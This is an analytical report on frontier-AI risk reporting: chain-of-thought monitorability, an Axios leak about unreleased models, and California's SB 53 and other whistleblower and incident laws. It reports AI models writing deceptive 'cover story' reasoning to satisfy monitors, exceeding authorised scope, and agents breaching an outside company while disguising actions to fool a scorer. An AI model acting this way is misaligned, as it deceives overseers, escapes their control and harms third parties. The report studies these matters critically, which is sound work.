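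The test used only one monitor in one simulation. Studies presented at ICML, a machine-learning conference, found situations where the written reasoning did help to catch problems. AISI could not easily check whether a different monitor would have done better, because OpenAI had temporarily asked it to process the full reasoning only with OpenAI's own models. AISI said this restriction made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare.

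OpenAI's own researchers conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki and colleagues, 2026) describes monitorability as a core pillar of the company's safety cases. It examines two indirect signs of monitorability: how well a model reasons without writing anything down, and how far it can control the contents of its chain of thought. Models with lower perplexity, which predict text better, also reason better without writing. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase control. The researchers call both measures imperfect, but their findings give some support to Pachocki's proposal, twelve days later, to use perplexity in a common limit on AI development, because such a limit would also slow the loss of visible reasoning.

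OpenAI had by then withheld a model because of a propensity finding, despite heavy commercial pressure. On September 28, Reuters cited a Wall Street Journal report that the company was shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release publicly in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. OpenAI does not appear to have published the test conditions or how often the model exceeded its scope, so outsiders can't tell whether GPT-6.1 was worse than GPT-6 or whether OpenAI had become stricter. GPT-6 had also attacked targets outside the scope of its task in UK AISI's simulations. The product line continued, since AISI used GPT-6.2 as a monitor soon afterwards.

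### The Axios report of November 24

In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) cites more than two dozen unnamed sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. They told her that both have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that "many employees" no longer believe these can be safely released. They said the models had been difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders think the problem can be fixed, while others want to stop training new models. Employees also worried that executives would put profit before safety.

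The most serious claim concerns oversight. Sources said that the most advanced internal models had shown patterns of hiding their reasoning entirely, or of writing deceptive "cover story" chains of thought to satisfy human monitors. Mills gives little of the evidence a reader would need to assess this claim:

- She quotes no transcripts, so readers can't judge whether the reasoning was false or merely incomplete.
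- She gives no rates. A model that writes a cover story in one task in ten is a very different problem from one that does so in one in a million.
- She does not name the models. They may be products close to release or research models that nobody intended to sell, like the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack.
- She does not describe the test conditions. Testers may have pressed the models to pursue a goal at any cost, as Apollo did, or given them ordinary work.

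The claim also combines things that published research keeps separate. The report describes models that reach complex conclusions while showing less of their work, under the heading "They know they're being watched". A model could do that because it no longer needs to write out the steps, without recognising that anyone is monitoring it. The phrase "to satisfy human monitors" also attributes a purpose to the model. Anthropic's hint experiments make false justifications entirely plausible, but they don't establish that purpose.

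AI leaders have long predicted that the technology will far surpass human intellect in virtually every field, but Mills writes that the internal models "have yet to cross that threshold". The one researcher she quotes on deception predicts that if developers make models that are smarter than people, these models will be able to "trick us successfully" and many current safety methods will stop working. This prediction is about later models, so it does not confirm what the other sources say about the present ones.

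Neither company denied the report in the replies that Axios published. A company that thought the whole story false would probably have said so, but neither company's reply addressed the claim about hidden reasoning. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", that the hardest safety work was still ahead, and that the company might slow down or hold models back even at a cost. Anthropic had already delayed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for a recent model to allow more time for security.

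This leak is better supported than the Q* story, which relied on two sources and a letter that OpenAI's board may never have received. The report has more than two dozen sources, who are unlikely to have all invented the same internal debate. Their accounts are weaker evidence of how common the worry is, since the companies employ thousands of people and those who talk to reporters are probably more worried than their colleagues. The report also does not make clear how many of its sources had seen the false reasoning themselves and how many had only heard about it.

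### What the headline and the retellings left out

Axios's headline, "AI employees sound alarm: models too powerful to ever release", was stronger than its story. The story attributes the doubt to many employees and does not support "ever", because some insiders think the problem is fixable. A different title in the page's code has employees fearing that the models are "too unsafe to release". A day later, Axios's *The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter* (Mills, 2026) summarised the report more cautiously, saying that recent advances had "raised questions" about whether future models could be safely released.

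Other outlets kept different parts of the original.

| Version | Who is worried | Can it be fixed? | Models do not yet far surpass people | Company replies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Axios, text | "Many employees" | Opinion divided | Included | Both |
| Daily Sabah | "Many employees" | Opinion divided | Left out | Both |
| Business Today | "Some employees" | Opinion divided | Left out | Both |
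| IBTimes UK | "AI staffers" | Only the call to stop training | Left out | Both |
| Tom's Hardware | "Multiple employees" | Only the call to stop training | Left out | Neither |

All four retellings, including the careful one in Daily Sabah, a Turkish newspaper, omit the caveat about the models' present abilities. Without it, readers can easily mistake the researcher's prediction about being tricked for a description of current models. Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed* quotes the prediction in full, under a subheading about whether this is the beginning of Skynet, the machine that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* presents a doubt that sources attributed to many employees as a direct warning from staff that the models are too dangerous to release.

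Some of the changes were small edits. Slashdot's *Anthropic, OpenAI Employees Fear Models Are Too Unsafe to Ever Release* (2026) combines "too unsafe" from one Axios title with "ever" from another, making a stronger claim than either. Its long extract includes the disagreement about whether the problem is fixable, then replaces the paragraph containing the caveat with an ellipsis. Raw Story's *Horror spreads as AI staffers secretly terrified new models 'too dangerous'* (2026) puts "too dangerous to release" in quotation marks in its full headline, though Axios does not attribute those words to any employee.

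A few outlets softened the story. Business Standard's *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules* reported that employees worry the models "could become" too capable to release safely, which presents a current doubt as a future one. The Hong Kong site unwire.hk's *Anthropic、OpenAI 開發中模型 實力太強難以控制 員工憂無法安全推出* (2026) usefully added that the internal debates did not mean either company had formally decided to stop developing or releasing models.

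One of the few readers to comment on Slashdot suspected that companies keep repeating the claim that their next model is too dangerous because it makes the model sound impressive. Companies do benefit from seeming powerful, but that doesn't explain well why employees would accuse their own executives of being out of touch and, in some cases, want training to stop. Anthropic had gone public only that month, and its shares fell below their initial price for the first time on the morning the report appeared, according to IBTimes UK, though the fall may have had other causes.

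### Congress and the companies respond

Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, wrote on the day of the report that employees "say they're building models too powerful to be safe". His summary left out the word "many" and the disagreement among employees. He called the story as important as the previous day's news about Nvidia, the chip company, which had just reinstated its chief executive. According to Raw Story, he wanted Democrats to prioritize oversight of AI developers and said the public deserved "to hear directly from these employees sounding the alarm".

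Senator Brian Schatz of Hawaii, also a Democrat, said "the risks are imminent and the alarm is nearly universal" and called it "absolutely indefensible" to leave the matter until next year. Axios had not reported near-universal alarm. According to Mills, Senator Mark Kelly asked for safeguards and independent examiners inside the companies, and Senator Bernie Sanders asked for an immediate pause in advanced development. Anthropic and OpenAI had promised something close to Kelly's request in September, when they agreed to admit outside evaluators.

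On August 10, Casar and dozens of other members of Congress had asked the companies for more information about the breaches. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline* that one question was whether a model had left instructions to help its successor escape its constraints. The Democrats also wanted the chief executives to testify under oath, but they were in the minority, and only the Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson, could arrange that. Both companies sent some information, but Casar complained in *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026) that neither had been transparent enough.

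Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that twenty House Democrats asked Altman in October to protect whistleblowers and to keep OpenAI's "model pause" in place until independent oversight existed. On November 18, OpenAI disclosed that its pause in training and testing its most capable models had lasted from September 20 to October 1, according to unwire.hk. If the members meant this pause, it had ended weeks before their request. OpenAI also said it now requires training environments for frontier models to be cut off from the internet.

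No committee appears to have held or announced a hearing on the Axios report by the beginning of December. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) tracks what lawmakers say they plan to investigate, and its entries for the week after the report are mostly about Nvidia. Democrats take control of both chambers on January 3, 2027, and gain the power to issue subpoenas. Casar would then no longer need the Speaker's cooperation as he did in August, though a committee would still have to decide that the subject deserved a hearing.

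The companies disclosed more about their plans than about their models. On November 30, Dario Amodei said that Anthropic had delayed pretraining for a new model by at least six weeks to improve its safeguards, and might extend the delay. His spokesperson had probably been referring to the same delay when speaking to Axios, but didn't give its length. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Hours later, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, argued for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people, because even a perfectly aligned system might be "beyond our control". Neither company appears to have published transcripts of the cover stories or figures for how often they occurred.

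UK AISI, which had been tracking the properties that make models monitorable in its pre-release tests of frontier models, published the most relevant independent evidence on December 2. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of these properties are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected when it published its May report. This is the same general trend that the Axios sources described, and it was found by a government laboratory with its own access to the models. That makes the sources' account more credible, but it does not confirm that any particular model writes cover stories to deceive the people monitoring it.

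## What the law makes reportable, and who is protected for reporting it

The employees who described unreleased models to Axios in November 2026 spoke anonymously. US whistleblower law mostly protects people who report that their employer has broken the law, and training a model with frightening capabilities is usually legal.

Thirteen current and former AI workers, eleven from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, had complained about this gap on June 4, 2024, in the open letter "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", which Saunders attached to his Senate testimony. The letter followed the revelation that OpenAI had used restrictive non-disclosure and non-disparagement agreements, according to Whistleblower Network News' *Open Letter from OpenAI Employees Highlights Concerns Around Oversight and Whistleblower Protections* (2024). Its signatories argued that ordinary whistleblower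 protections "focus on illegal activity", while many of the risks that worried them were "not yet regulated". Confidentiality agreements also stopped them from raising concerns with anyone except the companies that might be failing to deal with those concerns.

The signatories asked companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism about risk, and to set up an anonymous way for staff to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation. They accepted that staff should use such a route first where one existed, and should not release confidential information unnecessarily. Until a route existed, they wanted staff to be free to go public without retaliation, but companies were not obliged to agree to any of these requests.

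A year later, a report to California's governor by Bommasani and colleagues recommended clear whistleblower protections, along with legal safe harbours for outsiders who test models. LawAI, a legal research organisation, had pointed out that a draft of the report overlooked the state's existing law. Section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code already protected employees who reported a violation of any federal, state or local law to a government agency or inside the company, but not those who reported a danger that broke no law.

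### What California makes developers report

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) addressed part of the gap. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and places heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million.

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must also come about in one of three ways: the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; it carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or it evades the control of its developer or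 user. The definition excludes harm from a model that only repeats information available elsewhere, as well as falls in a company's share price. The law has no separate category for existential risk.

Developers must report "critical safety incidents", a much narrower group of events:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or injury;
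- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

Only deception is reportable before anyone has come to harm. A capability finding is never an incident by itself, however alarming the test score.

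A developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The state may pass reports on to legislators, the governor or the federal government, but the public has no right to see them. From January 1, 2027, the office must publish an annual summary with the details anonymised and combined, which may show how many incidents occurred but not which companies had them.

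The state learns about capability findings by other routes. Large developers must publish a framework that explains how they set and assess capability thresholds. When they release a model, they must publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, they must also send the Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using models internally. This requirement could cover unreleased models like those in the Axios report, although the state sees only a summary of tests that the company designed.

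Large developers must also comply with their own frameworks. If a company has written that it will add a safeguard when a model reaches a certain level, failing to do so is now illegal, and the state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. Some capability findings could therefore become evidence of lawbreaking. But companies write their own commitments, often in the "may consider" wording that Stelling and colleagues criticised, and commitments worded that way are hard to violate.

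### Who may report in California, and to whom

SB 53's new protection covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, whom it calls "covered employees". They may report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, even if nobody has broken a law. To be protected, they must have reasonable cause to believe the danger exists and report it to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with authority to investigate. This protection doesn't cover reports to journalists, so Axios's sources had good reason to stay anonymous.

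The general whistleblower law still protects other employees, and it covers more violations now that SB 53 has given companies new duties. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that any employee can now report to the authorities that a developer failed to disclose an incident, misled the public about catastrophic risk or ignored its own framework.

It is unclear who counts as a covered employee. LawAI suggests that the term could mean only safety team members who work on catastrophic risks, or could include everyone with some responsibility for information security. Courts may have to decide. SB 53 does not protect contractors or outside evaluators, even though companies rely on them for red-teaming. An outside tester like Apollo Research, which advised against deploying an early version of Claude Opus 4, would therefore have no protection under the law if it reported its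 findings to the attorney general.

LawAI also worries that the definition of catastrophic risk will deter people from reporting. As worded, it excludes a danger of 49 deaths and may exclude hundreds of deaths in separate incidents. New York's general whistleblower law, in contrast, covers a significant danger to even one person. A warning about extinction would involve enough deaths, but it may not meet the requirement that the danger be "specific" and "foreseeable". A researcher who reasons from a test result to human extinction through several unproven steps would find it hard to show either.

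The standard for reporting inside a large developer is lower. The company must give covered employees an anonymous channel, which they can use if they believe in good faith that there is a danger of this kind or a breach of SB 53. The person who reports gets monthly updates, and the company must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, except anyone a report accuses. If researchers had used such a channel in 2023, OpenAI would have had a record of whether the directors received a warning about Q*.

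Because the two standards differ, an employee who acts in good faith but lacks reasonable cause may use the channel but has no claim under SB 53's retaliation rule if the company discovers who made the report and punishes them.

If employees who meet the higher standard show that their report probably contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed them anyway, for legitimate reasons. The employer's heavier burden would matter in a dispute like the one between Leopold Aschenbrenner and OpenAI over whether his security memo to the board led the company to fire him. He lost his job before SB 53 existed, though, and a court might not have treated his memo as a warning of catastrophic risk.

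The state's own penalty for retaliation is at most $10,000, or 0.002% of the smallest revenue that makes a company a large developer. LawAI expects lawsuits by whistleblowers to be the better deterrent. It adds that the Office of Emergency Services has no clear power to make a company change its behaviour, and that the attorney general has no clear mandate to act unless someone has broken the law. A covered employee could therefore make a protected report about a danger that breaks no law and find that no official has the power to address it. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trust but Verify* that how California handles such questions will affect AI governance across the United States and abroad.

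### Three findings under SB 53

The table below applies the statute to a surprising gain in mathematics, a model that deceives its overseers in a test built to elicit deception, and agents that breach an outside company. It assumes that nobody has died or been injured. The entries are based on a reading of the statute's text, and a court could read some of it differently.

| Finding | Must the developer report an incident? | May an employee report it with protection? |
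| --- | --- | --- |
| Gain in mathematics | No | Probably not, unless the company broke a law in handling it |
| Deception in a test built to elicit it | No | Possibly, if there is other evidence of a catastrophic danger |
| Breach of an outside company | Probably not | Probably, if the employee reasonably believes it was illegal or points to a much larger attack |

Solving harder mathematics problems is neither an incident nor one of the three routes to catastrophe in the definition. A covered employee could argue that the same method would soon produce a model able to evade control, but a single mathematics score supports only the first of several steps in that argument. The letter that OpenAI researchers supposedly wrote about Q* would probably have failed this test, unless it contained evidence that the press never saw.

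An employee would be in a stronger position if the company's framework promised new safety tests after any large jump in ability and the company had skipped them. Any employee could then report the skipped tests as a violation, without having to show that mathematical ability is dangerous.

The law expressly exempts the second finding from incident reporting. If testers tell a model to pursue a goal at any cost, and it disables a monitor and lies about it, the developer doesn't have to report this as an incident, because the testers designed the situation to produce that behavior. The exemption is sensible, since companies would have a reason to run fewer deception tests if they had to report every test that produced deception. But it keeps some of the best early evidence out of the incident system. If the company releases the model, it must publish a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments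 and their results, though the summary might not describe the test.

If the same model disabled a monitor during ordinary coding work, the 15-day deadline could apply, provided the behaviour demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk. Axios did not report the test conditions, which affect whether California required an incident report. The state required none if models at OpenAI or Anthropic wrote "cover story" reasoning only in tests meant to provoke it, but may have required one if they did so in everyday internal use.

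The third finding resembles OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face. The definition of catastrophic risk includes autonomous cyberattacks as one route, but the agents did far less than a billion dollars of damage, and nobody is known to have been physically injured. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that SB 53 did not cover the attack and that the bill's author, State Senator Scott Wiener, considered this a mistake. The 15-day deadline also would not have helped Australia, which waited 83 days to hear from OpenAI about the Medicare breach.

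A possible counterargument is that some of the Hugging Face agents disguised their actions during a hacking test that wasn't designed to elicit deception, so the exemption for deception tests would not clearly apply. But the known cases were small trials, apparently meant to fool an automated scorer rather than OpenAI's staff. A regulator would have to decide whether that counted as deceiving the developer and whether it materially increased catastrophic risk.

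An employee could report a breach like this in two ways. The general whistleblower law applies if the employee reasonably believes that someone broke a law, such as one against unauthorised computer access. That belief may be hard to justify when no human ordered the intrusion, and in Australia the Medicare agent had reportedly broken no existing law. A covered employee could instead report a specific danger of a far larger attack and cite the intrusion as evidence.

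In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, the company wanted the law to require developers to monitor models in training or testing for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. Monitoring would make companies more likely to notice a breach, but legislators would also have to widen the definition of a critical safety incident to make companies report it.

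### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, follows California's approach but gives developers less time to report incidents. Under the law as Governor Kathy Hochul announced it in December 2025, large developers must report a safety incident within 72 hours of determining that it occurred. They face penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and the law creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). The shorter deadline helps only if an event is reportable, and a company may take weeks to determine what its agents did, as OpenAI's experience shows.

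Illinois's Senate Bill 315, passed in 2026, was the first law in the country to require third-party safety auditors, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). An auditor could see a worrying result that doesn't meet any definition of an incident and that no employee has reported. How much this helps depends on what auditors can examine and whom they can tell.

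The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act (2024) requires developers to report some general-purpose models based on the amount of computation used to train them, even without harm or a dangerous test result. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has capabilities that create "systemic risk", meaning large-scale effects on health, safety, security, rights or society. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model passing this threshold or of learning that it will, which can be before training ends. The developer can argue that its model is an exception.

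By a common estimate, training a standard language model takes six operations per parameter for each token of training text. A model with 200 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens would therefore use 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³, or 1.2 × 10²⁵, operations. Its developer would have to notify the Commission, but the training computation would be only about an eighth of California's threshold.

A company can easily calculate a model's training computation in advance, and it cannot avoid the notification requirement by choosing easy tests. But computation is a crude measure of danger, because a threshold based on it would include a large, harmless model and could miss a smaller, dangerous one trained with a new method. Regulators learn from the notification that a powerful model exists or is coming, but not what it can do.

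Other European duties cover the findings themselves. Developers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them, reduce the risks, and report serious incidents without undue delay. Companies can show that they comply by following the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which is voluntary. Signatories agree to send the EU's AI Office a report on each such model's risks and safeguards by the time the model goes on the European market. They also agree to file initial incident reports within two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

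The five-day category includes cyberattacks and has no billion-dollar minimum, so an attack like the one on Hugging Face fits it much better than it fits SB 53. It is less clear whether the duty would cover a research model that nobody intended to sell in Europe, like the one behind most of that attack.

The EU's whistleblower directive, which applies to breaches of the AI Act, also covers more people. Unlike SB 53, it protects contractors and, as LawAI notes, family members. It protects employees only if they report a breach of the law, but a company's failure to assess and reduce systemic risk is a breach, so an employee can report neglect of a danger before it has hurt anyone. The code goes further and asks companies not to retaliate against people who give authorities information about systemic risks, if they have reasonable grounds to believe the information.

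### Federal proposals in December 2026

At the start of December 2026, the United States had no federal whistleblower law written for AI. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Republican Senator Chuck Grassley introduced on May 15, 2025, would protect current and former employees and contractors who report violations of federal law, security weaknesses that might let outsiders steal AI technology, or a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger. The last category would cover some conduct that is dangerous but legal. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) reports that in late September Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. The bill was still pending on November 5.

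Congress might also replace the state laws. *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026) reports that President Trump tried to limit them that month with an executive order telling federal agencies to identify and challenge "onerous" state AI rules. Such an order can lead to lawsuits and threats to withhold funding, but only Congress or the courts can override a state law.

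On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill that would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years in exchange for national rules. Lau, Frame and Lennett (2026), in *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that these rules included two outside audits a year, mandatory reporting of critical incidents and penalties of up to $1 million a day. The draft also included whistleblower protections, according to Mondaq's *Congress Takes Aim At AI*.

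The two representatives then split the draft into separate bills. The safety rules went into the FRONTIER Act, introduced on July 23, and Trahan's office expected the package to replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal ones (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). The act would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents "an imminent catastrophic risk" (Crowell & Moring, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026). The Secretary could therefore act on a warning about a dangerous model even if its developer had followed the rules.

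After the Democrats won both chambers in November, Trahan began rewriting the bill. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version would override only state laws less strict than the federal one. It would also expand incident reporting and require disclosures and audits for recursive self-improvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. Any bill would still need the president's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

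If Congress passes weaker national rules, SB 53 does not apply wherever federal law pre-empts it. SB 53 also allows California to let developers report incidents under a federal system that is at least as strict as the state's own.

### How whistleblowers have fared in other industries

Legal protection matters only if people are willing to use it. AI has produced too few known whistleblower cases to study statistically, so *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines cases from other fields. The 30 cases were drawn at random from two public lists of notable whistleblowers. They date from 1978 to 2020 and come from 15 industries, including energy, finance and intelligence.

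At least 87% of the whistleblowers appeared to have acted partly for moral reasons. Many had other motives too. At least a third seemed to hold a grudge, and 27% had some financial incentive. A whistleblower with a grievance may still be sincere, so a board can't judge a warning only by whether the person who gave it is angry.

Between 57% and 67% of the 30 whistleblowers suffered retaliation. The lower figure counts only known cases, and the higher one also includes those where the evidence was unclear. Employers unjustly dismissed at least 20%, and at least four whistleblowers received death threats. Whistleblowing harmed the careers of roughly half.

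The whistleblowers' first reports split evenly, with 15 made inside the organisation and 15 outside. By the final report, at least 83% had gone outside. This suggests that many gave their employer a chance first and went outside only when that failed, as the "Right to Warn" signatories said staff should. In at least 40% of cases, doubt that anyone would act on a report helped discourage the whistleblower. SB 53's monthly updates and quarterly reports to directors may ease that doubt, but they can't give the attorney general the powers that office lacks.

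Beri and Baker stress that the sample consists of famous cases in which the whistleblower succeeded. It leaves out people who gave up or were not believed, and most who settled a problem quietly. Only 13% sought anonymity, probably because anonymous whistleblowers rarely become famous. The true rate of retaliation could be lower than in the sample, if famous cases are the most bitter, or higher, if retaliation silences people before they succeed. The sample is also small. Even if it were representative, 17 known cases of retaliation out of 30 would be consistent with a true rate from about 39% to 73%.

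Nearly all of these whistleblowers were reporting wrongdoing such as fraud or safety violations, and at least 90% of them knew its general scope. An investigator could check their reports by looking for false accounts or a skipped inspection. An AI researcher who warns that a model may soon be able to escape human control also lacks this advantage, because the warning is a prediction, which an investigator can't check in the same way.

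Beri and Baker recommend a well-funded AI whistleblower office that accepts anonymous reports and pays rewards. The Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties that result from their information, and Beri and Baker suggest a higher share for AI because staff may be giving up very lucrative careers. Neither SB 53 nor Grassley's bill offers rewards. Someone who reported a lawful danger would also get nothing from a percentage scheme, since there would be no penalty to share. Beri and Baker also propose an advice service, which would help more in that case because advisers could tell employees whether they have "reasonable cause" before they risk their jobs.

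## How vague wording changes the reading of a warning

Most people who report a danger describe its likelihood with words such as "possible" and "unlikely" instead of numbers. Readers often understand these words quite differently from the writer. American intelligence analysts discovered this by accident in 1951, and psychologists have since measured the difference, mostly using sentences about the climate.

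### What readers make of probability words

In March 1951, the Office of National Estimates, which wrote forecasts for the leaders of the US government, judged that an attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later, the head of the State Department's planning staff asked one of the forecasters, Sherman Kent, what odds he had in mind. Kent recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* that he answered about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The official was surprised because he and his colleagues had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the other members of the board that had agreed to the sentence what odds they had meant. Their answers ranged from about 20% to 80%, a disagreement they had not noticed while working on the text together.

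The phrase "serious possibility" was still ambiguous when the CIA surveyed its readers. In the agency's *Def of Estimative Expressions*, analysts most often took it to mean 60% and policy officials 70%, but only about half of each group came within ten points of the most common answer.

Kent proposed a small vocabulary with fixed meanings. "Almost certain" would mean about 93%, "probable" about 75%, "probably not" about 30% and "almost certainly not" about 7%, each with a margin of several points. He wanted to reserve "possible", without a modifier, for important events whose chances nobody could estimate, and to ban phrases like "serious possibility". Some colleagues laughed, and one accused him of giving language a "bogus precision". He gave up trying to print a table of the terms in every estimate.

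The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, did adopt such a table. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty*, tested whether it worked. They recruited 223 volunteers around the University of Illinois and showed them 13 sentences based on the panel's 2007 report. For each sentence, the volunteers gave the probability they thought the scientists intended and the lowest and highest values they considered plausible. One group saw only the sentences, and another could look up the IPCC's table at any time. The figures below are the percentages of volunteers whose lowest and highest values both fell within the table's range.

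| Word | Official meaning | Without the table | With the table |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Very likely | Over 90% | 3.1% | 6.0% |
| Likely | Over 66% | 7.7% | 16.4% |
| Unlikely | Under 33% | 9.2% | 23.9% |
| Very unlikely | Under 10% | 4.6% | 7.5% |

This measure is strict, since one value outside the range counts against a reader. But the volunteers' best guesses were also too close to 50%. Several of the sentences with "unlikely" contained clumsy double negatives that could have confused people, though the researchers found no systematic difference between sentences that used the same word.

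A much larger study, *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* by Budescu, Por and colleagues, gave the same result. It collected almost 11,000 valid responses in 24 countries and 17 languages. Most respondents took "very likely" to mean around 70%, according to Fordham University, where Budescu works.

Readers understood probability terms better when numbers appeared next to them. In the international study, readers who saw "very likely (greater than 90%)" in the sentence came closer to the intended meaning than readers who had a separate table, and they distinguished the terms better. Putting the numbers in the sentence doubled the share of correct readings for the most extreme terms. In *Verbal probabilities*, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) tested four formats on 924 people, using the US intelligence agencies' list of terms. Only numbers in brackets beside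 the word made a substantial difference.

Another solution is to define the words the way people already use them. In *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*, Budescu (2016) describes a vocabulary he and his colleagues built from Americans' everyday usage. British and Australian readers interpreted it consistently about 40% of the time, compared with 26% for the IPCC's definitions.

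Either solution requires the writer to have a number in mind. IPCC authors choose their words from a table that matches terms to probabilities, but AI companies often use phrases that don't correspond to any probability.

### "Cannot rule out" and "precautionary"

When OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it could not rule out a Critical level of cyber skill in Astra, it claimed only that its evidence was too weak to exclude that level. This is close to what Kent wanted "possible" to mean. "Could not rule out" would be accurate whether OpenAI privately put the chance at 2% or 70%.

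What a company can rule out also depends on how much it has tested. Suppose a model fails a dangerous task in all ten attempts. A model with a true success rate of 26% would still fail ten times in a row about 5% of the time, so the testers can't confidently exclude a rate that high. After 300 failures in a row, they could exclude rates above about 1% with the same confidence. A company that has barely tested its model can therefore say "cannot rule out" about almost anything.

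Readers who are already worried may take "cannot rule out" as a discreet admission that the model has the ability, while sceptics can reply that nobody can rule out anything. But when a company was willing to rate its earlier models below a level and no longer is, something in the evidence has changed. OpenAI was in that position with Astra, having rated its earlier models below Critical.

Calling a decision "precautionary" means that the company acted before it had proof, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI did with ChatGPT agent in 2025. A headline that such a model can help make a biological weapon therefore overstates what is known. But the company's admission that it has no proof is not a reason to dismiss the decision.

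A precautionary rating also doesn't show how likely the company thinks the danger is. If safeguards cost $10 million and would prevent a $10 billion disaster, they are worth buying at any probability above 0.1%. A company may therefore sensibly act on a remote possibility if its safeguards are cheap, but wait for much stronger evidence if they are expensive. To interpret the rating, a regulator would need to know roughly how likely the company considers the danger and what result would lead it to lift the rating. If the company doesn't specify that result, the precaution can become permanent without anyone learning whether it was necessary.

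### "Too dangerous to release": GPT-2

The phrase "too dangerous to release" is strongly associated with GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced on February 14, 2019. It had 1.5 billion parameters and could continue a short prompt with several paragraphs of plausible text. At the time, researchers commonly published such models for anyone to download. OpenAI published a much smaller version and withheld the full one, citing concerns about "malicious applications". It listed misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or fake posts on social media, and spam and phishing. None of these came close to a catastrophic risk as today's laws define it.

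OpenAI called its decision an experiment and wrote that it was not sure the decision was right. The Guardian's headline was that the text generator "may be too dangerous to release, say creators". The headline kept some of the doubt but left out OpenAI's list of fairly ordinary harms, so a reader could imagine something far worse.

The company released larger versions in May and August and the full model on November 5, 2019, when it reported seeing no strong evidence of misuse. By then, two graduate students at Brown University had built and published their own copy of about the same size, using roughly $50,000 worth of cloud computing.

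OpenAI concluded that a staged release had been worthwhile because it gave outside researchers time to study misuse and how to detect machine-written text. It also hoped to start a discussion about what AI researchers should publish, before they built anything more dangerous. Critics concluded that the company had exaggerated the danger for publicity and kept the model from academics who could have examined its flaws. They also argued that withholding it achieved little if two students could reproduce it.

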